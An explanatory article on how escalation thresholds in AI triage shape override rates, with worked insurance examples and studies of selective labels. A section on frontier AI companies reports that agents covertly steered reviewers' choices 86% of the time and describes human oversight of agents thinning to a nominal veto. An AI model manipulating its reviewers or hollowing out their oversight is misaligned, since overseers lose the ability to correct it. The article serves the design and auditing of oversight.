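# AI triage and escalation thresholds: how choosing which cases humans review changes the override rate

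## How AI triage works and what an override rate counts

In AI triage, an AI system decides most cases itself and sends the rest to people. A case may be an insurance claim, a social media post, a bank transaction, a medical scan, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. The person who receives a case can keep the AI's decision or change it, and a change is called an override. Organisations divide the number of overrides by some total to get an override rate, which they use to measure how good the AI is or how closely people watch it. But the rate also depends on which cases reach people, and the AI system often plays a large part in choosing them.

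### One claim, from invoice to payout

Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes what happens when a dog owner in Germany uploads a vet's invoice. Software extracts the text, AI models check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data, and the claim goes to a human expert if the result is uncertain. In 2025 Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet claims fully automatically and paid simple claims within a few hours.

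To identify uncertain cases, software needs a numerical measure of uncertainty. This is usually a confidence score, the system's own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its decision on a case is to be right. The system compares the score with an escalation threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, it would pay a claim scored 0.96 without human review but escalate a claim scored 0.84, which means sending it to a reviewer. Escalated claims make up the review queue. The reviewer reads the invoice and either upholds the system's decision or overrides it, perhaps because the policy excludes the treatment. If the threshold were 0.97, both claims would go to the reviewer.

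Triage is only as reliable as its confidence scores. In a well-calibrated system, 90% of decisions scored 0.9 are right. An overconfident system gives high scores to bad decisions, so they never enter the review queue.

Some systems use two thresholds because their models output the probability of one particular answer, rather than their confidence in whichever answer they chose. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) applies this method to deciding whether two database records match. The software accepts pairs with a high probability of a match, rejects pairs with a low one, and sends the rest to people. A match probability of 0.03 means the model is confident that the records don't match, so people still review the cases where the model is least confident, as they do with a single threshold.

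### Which cases reach a reviewer

The standard rule in AI triage is to escalate doubtful cases. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), which studies a system that marks each case "Proceed" or "Review", says a good triage policy should be right on the cases it automates and escalate the ones it would otherwise get wrong. A system that did this perfectly would escalate only the cases it would get wrong. Attentive reviewers would then override every case they saw, so an override rate of 100% would mean that the triage worked.

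Other queues hold suspicious cases. Lemonade, an American insurer, says roughly 55% of its claims were automated at the end of 2025. Its claims bot passes claims to humans when it "identifies concerns" or is "not authorized to settle" them, and the limits on its authority need not depend on its confidence. Companies that run AI agents often have a second AI, a monitor, flag suspicious actions. Reviewers of these flags may override very few of the agents' actions and still do their job well. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions raises 10,000 false alarms per million of them (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). If real misconduct is rare, most flagged actions are harmless and reviewers are right to let them stand.

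Some organisations escalate only adverse decisions, those that go against the person concerned. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, applies a rule of this kind in WISeR, a trial that uses AI in prior authorization (approval of a treatment before Medicare pays for it). A licensed clinician must conduct a medical review of every "non-affirmation", a finding against coverage. Under an adverse-only rule, reviewers can correct wrong refusals but never see wrong approvals, so the override rate leaves out wrong approvals. AI refusals can also be hard to count. According to a text on WISeR hosted by Warren County, New Jersey, the clinician makes any recommendation against coverage, "not a machine". On that wording, there is no AI refusal to override, so a log could record zero overrides however often the clinician and the software disagreed.

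Irreversible actions are another common trigger for human review, especially with AI agents, which can delete files or send money. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, advises organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. Such rules can send people cases where the AI reports high confidence. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) presents a healthcare system in which AI agents check one another's work and can call in a clinician. When the system requested human review even though agents reported confidence above 0.90, it had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. If those confidence scores are accurate, many of the decisions in such a queue are correct, and reviewers should override them less often than decisions in a queue of doubtful cases from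 the same AI.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns that experts examine high-stakes outputs more closely, which can raise the override rate for those outputs even if they are no worse than others. It also notes that seeing a low quality score beside an output may make experts more likely to override it.

Selective routing means picking cases by any rule other than a single confidence threshold. Organisations can combine such rules, as Lemonade does.

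A case can also reach a person by appeal after the decision. The affected person, rather than the AI, selects these cases. This selection affects the appeal overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. In WISeR, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. A doctor who gives up after the first refusal therefore never appears in the appeal figures. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out more generally that people may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that appealing will count against them, so a small number of appeals is poor evidence of satisfaction.

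### Who sets the threshold

Managers can set the threshold by hand. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) describes compliance software that uses two thresholds to sort material into three groups. Auditors can adjust the trade-off between how much the software handles and how often it errs. If the review queue later shrinks, people can at least check the setting and ask whoever chose it.

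Software can also tune the threshold. *LEASH* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, although it escalates to a stronger AI model rather than to a person. Its designers choose what share of tasks to escalate. The software then ranks a set of reference tasks by uncertainty and places the threshold at the matching point in the ranking. For a target of 20%, the threshold is the score that the most uncertain fifth of the tasks exceed. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on the probability of failure. If a team used the same method to fill a human review queue and the AI then improved evenly on all tasks, people would still receive about a fifth of the cases after recalibration, but those cases would contain fewer mistakes.

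Alternatively, nobody sets a threshold and the model determines when to escalate. In one design in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025), the AI recognises its own limits and starts the handoff, guided by a confidence gate. Agents built on large language models often have no such gate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe that every action an agent takes, such as calling a tool or committing a code change, contains an implicit decision not to escalate. The best threshold depends on how harmful an error is relative to the value of a reviewer's time, but they found that the models' implicit thresholds varied widely, even within one model family, and that neither size nor architecture predicted them. An organisation that replaces one model with another may therefore change its review queue unintentionally.

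In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an AI agent requests human input through an orchestrator, a coordinating program that decides whether a person sees the request.

### Two rates from one set of overrides

Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this provision into a checklist for hiring software. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output.

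An override rate counts only the cases in which a reviewer changed the AI's decision. The rate also depends on which changes an organization records as overrides. An insurer that logs a €10 correction to a payout as an override will report more overrides than one that logs only approvals changed to denials.

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims in a month and escalates 500 of them, and reviewers override 100. The override rate per reviewed case is 100 divided by 500, or 20%. The override rate per decision is 100 divided by 10,000, or 1%. Both are correct descriptions of the same month, and a reader who meets either without its denominator cannot tell which it is. A simple identity connects them:

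override rate per decision = override rate per reviewed case × share of decisions reviewed

In the example, 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The two rates are equal only if people review every decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes one such system, Project Nemo, in which AI agents make recommendations on claims and a claims professional makes every payout decision. When people review only some decisions, a new threshold changes the share reviewed and usually the mix of cases in the queue.

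Neither rate includes uncorrected errors, which are the mistakes among the 9,500 claims that nobody reviewed and the mistakes that reviewers saw and let through. The detection rate measures how well reviewers perform, as the share of wrong AI decisions in the queue that they override. If 125 of the 500 escalated decisions were wrong and all 100 overrides were justified, the detection rate is 80%. Calculating it requires knowing about the other 25 wrong decisions, which an override log does not record.

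### Three explanations of a falling rate

Suppose the override rate per reviewed case falls from 20% to 10% over a year. The AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have become lax. According to *LAAF*, review tends to decay into approval without real scrutiny when reviewers have too much to do or when the AI's output reads fluently. Both changes can also happen together. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because they spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right.

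A third explanation is that the review queue changed, which can happen even if the AI is as accurate and the reviewers are as careful as before. The insurer may have raised the threshold, which would add easier claims to the queue, or started escalating large claims regardless of score. It may also have bought a different model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Switching from the first to the second would shrink the queue by about a quarter with hardly any change in accuracy.

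Workload can also change which cases people review. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a fleet of agents can increase its output until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the gate. Skimming makes review less careful, while a weaker gate changes which cases are routed to reviewers, and an override log may not show which happened. Routing more cases to reviewers can also make them less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire a little with each escalation, and finds that a system that escalates more may end up less safe. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people.

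Failures are hardest to notice when a type of case drops out of review altogether. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes how a clinical AI that learns from doctors' overrides could stop making a recommendation that some patients need. Doctors cannot override advice that never appears, so the override rate stays low and the other routine indicators look healthy while the system fails those patients.

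The question is how much of a change in the override rate comes from the choice of cases, and what an organisation would have to measure to find out. This becomes pressing where AI does most of the work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading AI developers are passing work, review and eventually decisions to AI agents. Agents already write over 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. People review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, mostly after AI monitors have flagged it. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

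In a company run like this, an override is one of the few visible signs that a person is directing the work. A month without any could mean that the agents behaved well, that reviewers approved whatever came up, or that the filters sent reviewers the wrong 50 transcripts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the end point abstractly as a veto "preserved in form but never exercisable in force". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists among its open problems how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to track the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, but they don't expect any single metric to capture it.

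Pistillo and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary override count with a test in which a company plants flawed proposals among those its agents submit for human authorization, then reports the share that people override. This measures a detection rate, because the testers know which proposals are flawed. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covertly favoured, which suggests that the scores could be low. Airport security in the United States already uses this method, projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. The method probably overstates somewhat how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. As of November 2026, no AI company had published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitors flag.

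## How a moved threshold changes the override rate: the arithmetic

Suppose an insurer's AI decides 100,000 claims in a year and gives each decision a confidence score. The insurer sorts the claims by score into four bands, from A (most confident) to D (least confident).

| Band | Claims | Share wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 |
| B | 25,000 | 4% | 1,000 |
| C | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 |
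| D | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |

The AI decides 4,800 claims wrongly, or 4.8% of the total. Confidence is a useful guide to where the errors are, since band D holds 5% of the claims and more than 40% of the errors. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, they average 0.995 in band A, 0.96 in B, 0.85 in C and 0.60 in D.

In this example, reviewers override 80% of the wrong decisions they see and none of the correct ones. That rate stays the same however long or dull the queue gets, which may not be true of real reviewers. Because the AI and the reviewers are held constant, any change in the override rate comes from which cases are sent for review.

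### One AI, five review queues

With the threshold between bands B and C, the insurer escalates C and D. Reviewers receive 15,000 claims, of which the AI decided 3,500 wrongly, and they override 2,800 of those decisions. The override rate is therefore 18.7% of reviewed claims and 2.8% of all decisions. Of the AI's 4,800 errors, 2,000 stand. Reviewers missed 700 of these, and the other 1,300 were in bands A and B, which nobody reviewed.

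| Bands reviewed | Cases reviewed | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5,000 | 1,600 | 32.0% | 1.6% | 3,200 |
| C and D | 15,000 | 2,800 | 18.7% | 2.8% | 2,000 |
| B, C and D | 40,000 | 3,600 | 9.0% | 3.6% | 1,200 |
| All four | 100,000 | 3,840 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 960 |
| B and C | 35,000 | 2,000 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2,800 |

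Suppose the insurer wants to save on review and lowers the threshold until only band D goes to people. The override rate per reviewed case rises from 18.7% to 32%, because the claims that left the queue were easier than the ones that stayed. The rate per decision drops from 2.8% to 1.6%, because people correct fewer errors in total. The AI still makes 4,800 errors, but 1,200 more of them now go uncorrected. A manager might wrongly conclude from the 32% that the AI had got worse, or from the 1.6% that it had got better.

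Escalating fewer cases normally raises the override rate per reviewed case and lowers the rate per decision. The exception is a change that keeps the contested cases away from reviewers. In the last row of the table, the insurer reviews bands B and C but lets the AI decide band D alone, perhaps because those claims take longest to check. The queue is only an eighth smaller than when reviewers check B, C and D, but the override rate falls from 9.0% to 5.7% per reviewed case and from 3.6% to 2.0% per decision. On a dashboard that shows only overrides, the AI would appear to have improved, even though uncorrected errors more than double.

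Error rates can mislead in a similar way. When the insurer adds band C to a queue that held only band D, the error rate falls from 40% to 23.3% among reviewed claims and from 2.9% to 1.5% among unreviewed claims, although the AI's decisions have not changed. Both rates fall because band C has a lower error rate than band D but a higher one than the rest of the unreviewed claims.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows this kind of improvement in real data. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions that MPs had asked British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, under eight set-ups of the prompt and output. The default set-up agreed with human coders on 69.6% of questions. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same label, its accuracy rose to 79.0% without any label changing. An organisation that escalates disputed cases and then quotes accuracy on the rest would report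 a similar gain. It would also never review questions like the 191 on which all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, though the coders may have been wrong on some of those.

A very high override rate doesn't prove that triage is good either. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent on 60 cases, and it got 39 right. After seeing where the agent failed, the researchers devised an escalation rule that picked out two cases, both of them errors. A competent reviewer would have overridden both, making the override rate 100% of reviewed cases. The other 58 decisions included 19 errors, so the reviewer would have seen only two of the agent's 21 errors.

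Computer scientists study the automated side of this split under the name selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a system by its coverage and its selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which in the simplest version is their error rate. When the insurer escalates C and D, coverage is 85% and selective risk is 1.5%, and the override rate is calculated only from the other 15% of cases.

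*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a formula for the best possible triage. If a system with overall accuracy *a* ranks its decisions perfectly and decides a share *c* of cases alone, it makes no errors on those cases as long as *c* is no larger than *a*; above that, its accuracy on them is *a*/*c*. The insurer's AI is right on 95.2% of claims and decides 85% alone, so perfect ranking would put all 4,800 errors into the queue of 15,000. Reviewers would override 3,840 of them. The override rate per reviewed case would be 25.6% instead of 18.7%, and uncorrected errors would fall from 2,000 to 960. At a fixed queue size, a higher override rate can therefore mean better confidence scores.

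### Three ways to reach 9.3%

If the override rate for the queue of C and D halved from 18.7% the following year, at least three different scenarios could explain the drop.

| What changed | Cases reviewed | Overrides | Override rate per reviewed case | Override rate per decision | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 error-free cases joined the queue | 30,000 | 2,800 | 9.3% | 2.8% | 2,000 |
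| The detection rate halved to 40% | 15,000 | 1,400 | 9.3% | 1.4% | 3,400 |
| The AI's errors halved in every band | 15,000 | 1,400 | 9.3% | 1.4% | 1,000 |

The added cases in the top row come from bands A and B, and the AI happened to decide them correctly. Uncorrected errors range from 1,000 to 3,400 across the table, and the insurer can't tell from the 9.3% which row describes its year. The rate per decision helps a little, since it stays at 2.8% if only the queue has grown. But it falls to 1.4% both when reviewers become careless and when the AI improves, and those are the two explanations the insurer most needs to tell apart.

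*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. Like Pistillo and colleagues, it also recommends testing reviewers with planted faults, which could show which of the two explanations is right. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted faults, 1,400 overrides imply about 3,500 wrong decisions in the queue, as many as the year before. If they catch 80%, 1,400 overrides imply 1,750 wrong decisions, and the AI has improved.

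The paper goes too far, though, in holding that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. The chance of a careful reviewer making no overrides depends on the error rate in that operator's own queue and the number of cases in it. A reviewer who receives 100 claims from band A and catches 80% of errors has a 67% chance of finding nothing to override.

Mistaken overrides would make the override rate even harder to interpret. If reviewers also changed 1% of the right decisions they saw, the queue of B, C and D would yield 355 extra overrides, each turning a right decision into a wrong one. The rate would rise from 9.0% to 9.9%.

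### The marginal case and the average case

When a higher threshold brings new cases into the queue, the override rate falls if reviewers override the AI less often on those cases than on the ones already there. A class's average mark falls in the same way when a new student scores below it.

Let *t* be the escalation threshold. Let f(s) be the density of scores, which measures how thickly cases cluster around a score *s*, and let F(t) be the share of all cases that score below *t*. Let g(s) be the probability that a reviewer overrides a case with score *s*. The override rate per decision, O(t), adds up the overrides at every score below the threshold:

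O(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g(s) f(s) ds

The rate per reviewed case, R(t), is this total divided by the share reviewed:

R(t) = O(t) / F(t)

Differentiating with the quotient rule, and replacing O(t)/F(t) with R(t), gives

dR/dt = (f(t) / F(t)) × (g(t) − R(t))

The fraction f(t)/F(t) cannot be negative, so whether the override rate rises or falls depends on the sign of g(t) − R(t). Raising the threshold lowers the rate whenever reviewers are less likely to override a case that only just enters the queue than the average case already there. The fraction scales the change, so the rate moves faster when many cases lie close to the threshold compared with the number already in the queue.

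In the insurer's bands, reviewers override 32% of claims in D, 12% in C, 3.2% in B and 0.4% in A. Adding the 25,000 claims in band B to the 15,000 in C and D lowers the queue's average override rate from 18.7% to 9.0%.

Suppose calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 and reviewers catch 80% of errors, so g(s) = 0.8 × (1 − s). At a threshold of 0.9, the average escalated case scores 0.7 and R is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Reviewers would override a case at the threshold only 8% of the time. Since f is 2 and F is 0.8, dR/dt = 2.5 × (0.08 − 0.24) = −0.4. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore lowers the override rate by 0.4 percentage points.

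The override rate per decision follows a simpler rule, dO/dt = g(t) f(t). This derivative is never negative, so raising the threshold cannot reduce the rate. If reviewers make no mistaken overrides, each additional override removes one uncorrected error. Both rules assume that g does not change when the threshold moves. If a longer queue tires reviewers, the override rate per reviewed case falls further than its formula predicts.

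The same gap between margin and average arises in studies of police searches. Researchers used the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, to judge how much suspicion officers required before searching people of different races. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain how this can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. The lower hit rate makes it look as though officers search black drivers on weaker suspicion, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

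Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with identical search rates and hit rates, but with a different group facing the lower threshold in each. They found in data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina that the problem can produce misleading results in practice too.

Override rates share this weakness. Two insurers with the same threshold can report different rates because one of them receives more claims that are very hard for its AI. Neither rate shows what reviewers would do with the cases that a higher threshold would add. An insurer thinking of moving its threshold would learn more from the override rate among claims that scored just under it, which estimates g(t) directly.

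### When confidence is uninformative or misleading

If confidence scores were pure noise, g would be the same at every score, and moving the threshold would not change the override rate per reviewed case. The insurer's reviewers would override 3.84% of the claims they saw, whether they saw 15,000 or 50,000. With a random queue of 15,000, they would correct 576 errors and leave 4,224 uncorrected, more than twice as many as they would leave if the same number of claims were chosen using informative scores. An override rate that barely changes when the threshold moves is therefore a reason to check the scores.

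If the AI is more confident in the cases where it errs more often, g(t) exceeds R(t) and a higher threshold raises the override rate. Suppose the AI were least confident about band A and most confident about band D. Reviewers would override 0.4% of reviewed cases if only A were escalated, 1.2% if A and B were, and 2.4% if A, B and C were. In that last case, the insurer would have reviewed 95% of all claims but none from band D, which has the most errors.

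A system can have this fault for some groups of people even when its average results don't show it. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five sets of images and text. In all five, average accuracy rose as the classifiers abstained on more of their least confident cases. But in CelebA, a set of photographs used to test recognition of hair colour, accuracy fell for the group that the model served worst, because the model's more confident predictions about that group were more likely to be wrong.

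On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, having the model abstain on half the cases raised its accuracy on the cases it answered from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. An insurer's overall override rate could change as the formula predicts even if, for one kind of claimant, the threshold sends the model's correct decisions to reviewers and lets its mistakes through.

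The same threshold can also flag very different shares of labels in systems of similar accuracy. Yorke's eight set-ups were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, but a rule that flagged every label with a score below 0.99 flagged from 0.9% to 41.0% of labels, depending on the set-up. In the default set-up it flagged 36.0%, and the remaining labels were 83.6% accurate, which implies that about 55% of the flagged labels disagreed with the human coders.

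When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9% of questions, or about 11. Accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, against 68.5% overall, because the scores were close to 1 for almost every label, right or wrong. Yorke warns that the software may have read the score before the final answer, so this is weak evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident. It is better evidence that changing the prompt can nearly empty a review queue while the threshold and the accuracy barely change.

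### Why reviewed cases cannot reveal the errors outside the queue

With C and D escalated, the threshold catches 3,500 of the AI's 4,800 errors, or 73%. An insurer that relied on its own records would get 100%, because every recorded error came from the review queue. Medical researchers call this verification bias. When doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive, the test seems to miss fewer sick people than it does.

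Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them and normal in 400. Of the abnormal group, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the normal group, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

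In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that takes the disease rate among checked patients with a given test result and applies it to everyone with that result. Two thirds of the 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and an eighth of the 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The correction works only if some patients with normal results were checked. A strict confidence threshold leaves the insurer with no equivalent of those 40 biopsies. The choice of whom to check must also depend only on the test result. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, if other patient information influences this choice, it affects the test's predictive values, the chances that a positive or negative result is correct.

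In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show that such selection can mislead badly. They trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients sent by their doctors for an invasive heart examination. A patient with a normal ECG may still have this examination because of worrying symptoms or blood results. Among examined patients, a normal ECG can therefore occur alongside disease that the ECG does not show, and a model can learn a false link between normal ECGs and disease.

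On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients. These scores are not fully comparable, because the models predicted a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested ones. But models trained on forms of heart disease that do show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

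Insurers could make the same mistake if the only confident approvals people reviewed were those with a fraud tip. Reviewers would override many of these, and anyone who applied that override rate to all confident approvals would greatly overestimate the AI's errors.

The wider difficulty is the selective labels problem, described in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017). In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant, so the known outcomes come from a group that judges picked. As D'Amour notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

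Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers, such as some judges releasing more defendants than others. An insurer could apply the idea if its offices received similar claims but used different thresholds. Reviews at the offices that check band B would show what errors the other offices are missing in that band. If no office reviews band A, the errors in that band remain unknown.

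Statistical reweighting, which gives more weight to reviewed cases that resemble unreviewed ones, has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that such methods assume every case had some chance of entering the data, an assumption that is rarely reasonable under selective labels.

A randomised trial can recover some of the missing information. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's bail recommendation, and analysed 1,891 first arrests. The judge went against the algorithm in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure doesn't show which of them was right. Randomisation let the researchers estimate how much the recommendations changed the judge's error rate, and they found no significant improvement.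 They could calculate only a range for the error rate of the algorithm acting alone, because nobody knows what defendants who had to post cash bail would have done without that requirement. From that range they could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

### Worst-case bounds

Without information about the unreviewed cases, an analyst can only give a range for the AI's overall error rate. Suppose the insurer escalates C and D and knows that the queue contained 3,500 errors. The AI could be right on all 85,000 unreviewed claims or wrong on all of them, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 88.5%. The range is 85 points wide because 85% of claims went unreviewed. If the insurer has only the override log and doesn't know how many errors reviewers missed, the range runs from 2.8% to 100%.

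According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski applied them to questions of cause and effect in 1990, and Manski and Molinari (2020) used them on the early pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so the test results alone could only narrow the infection rate to a range at least 99.5 percentage points wide.

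To narrow the range, they assumed that untested people were no more likely to have the virus than tested people, since getting a test usually required symptoms or contact with a known case. That reduced the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%, after allowing for inaccurate tests.

For the insurer, this assumption means that unreviewed claims are wrong no more often than reviewed ones. Since 23.3% of the queue is wrong, the overall error rate would lie between 3.5% and 23.3%. If the insurer also trusts that errors never become more common as confidence rises, it can use band C's 15% as a ceiling for A and B, which lowers the upper limit to 16.3%. The true rate is 4.8%. An auditor who suspects the confidence scores are misleading can't rely on either assumption.

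### What a random sample of unreviewed cases would add

An insurer can check a claim that went unreviewed, whereas a court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Checking a sample of unreviewed cases is called below-threshold testing. The name fits banks, where a higher alert score means more suspicion, so unreviewed cases fall below the threshold. Where the score measures confidence instead, they fall above it.

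Suppose the insurer picks 1,000 of the 85,000 unreviewed claims at random and has experts check them thoroughly. They would find about 15 errors, which implies 1,275 errors among all unreviewed claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 2,100. The actual number is 1,300. Adding the 3,500 errors in the queue gives an overall AI error rate between about 4.2% and 5.6%. Checking just over 1% of the unreviewed claims therefore narrows the range for the error rate from 85 percentage points to 1.4.

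The experts have to be better at finding errors than the ordinary reviewers. If they detected 80% of errors, they would find only 12, and the insurer would estimate the total at 1,020. A second independent reading of each claim would reduce this problem.

Estimates from small samples can be badly off when errors are rare. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected share of cancers that the scan catches is 57% if the 40 biopsies find five cancers, 77% if they find two, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also simulated a screening programme in which 10% of the 5,000 participants had the definitive test, and the corrected estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study in which all 100 people had that test. If the insurer sampled only 100 unreviewed claims, it would have a 21% chance of finding no errors, and that result would still be compatible with as many as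 2,500 errors outside the queue.

Sampling also helps explain the 9.3%. If the AI now makes half as many errors, the error rate among unreviewed claims drops from 1.5% to about 0.8%, whereas careless reviewing leaves it at 1.5%. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 8 errors if the AI had improved and 15 if it had not, a difference small enough that chance could hide it. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 38 or 76, which is easier to tell apart, but the insurer would have a third more reviewing to do.

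Drawing more of the sample from band B, where errors are eight times as common as in A, could make better use of the same review effort, as long as the totals are adjusted for the uneven sampling. Reviewing those claims would also show how many more errors a higher threshold could correct. At an error rate of 4%, sending all of band B to reviewers would add 25,000 reviews and correct about 800 more errors, or one for every 31 claims reviewed.

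## Why escalation thresholds move: models of cost and workload

Adding band B to the insurer's review queue would correct about one error for every 31 reviews. At $10 a review, each correction would cost about $310, which is worth paying if an error costs $2,000 but not if it costs $200. An organisation can therefore have good reasons to leave some errors uncorrected. When its costs, staffing or AI change, it may also have good reasons to move its threshold, which changes the override rate.

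### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's decision on a case is right, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of an error. Letting the decision stand has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Escalating it costs *c*, provided the reviewer always finds the right answer. Escalation is cheaper when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the only threshold that minimises expected cost is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 0.95. At that confidence, one in 20 decisions is wrong, so accepting a decision without review costs $10 on average, the same as reviewing it. If a busy queue raises the cost of a review to $40, counting the harm from delaying other cases, the threshold falls to 0.80.

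If the insurer compared each band's average confidence with the threshold, it would review bands C and D at 0.95 but only D at 0.80. In the previous section, lowering the threshold this way raised the override rate from 18.7% to 32% of reviewed cases. The change leaves another 1,200 errors uncorrected, at a cost of $240,000, but saves $400,000 by avoiding 10,000 reviews.

Escalation is less valuable when reviewers miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors, as the insurer's do, the two thresholds drop to about 0.94 and 0.75. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can pass its task to a senior one. If the senior is right with probability *q*, the threshold at the end of the task is q − c/L, so a senior who is right 98% of the time would lower the 0.95 threshold to 0.93. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because escalating then also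 saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps.

The cost of an error also varies by case. With a $10 review, the threshold is 0.80 for a claim where a mistake would cost $50 and 0.998 for one where it would cost $5,000. An insurer that follows the rule will send reviewers many large claims that the AI has probably decided correctly, so a low override rate on those claims does not mean the reviews are wasted.

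Language models that choose when to escalate often don't follow the cost rule, but a fixed threshold can also escalate too many or too few cases if the confidence scores are biased. If a system's confidence is always 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.90.

### When a reviewer would do no better

A low confidence score means that the AI may be wrong, but not that a person would be right. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, work out the best rule when people can review at most a share *b* of cases. For any given AI model, it is to escalate a case when

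expected loss from the AI's decision − expected loss from the human's decision > t

The cut-off *t* is zero if people have time to review every case they would handle better than the AI. Otherwise, it is just high enough to keep the queue within the limit. The rule in effect ranks cases by how much a person would improve on the AI, so a case that both would handle badly may rightly stay with the AI.

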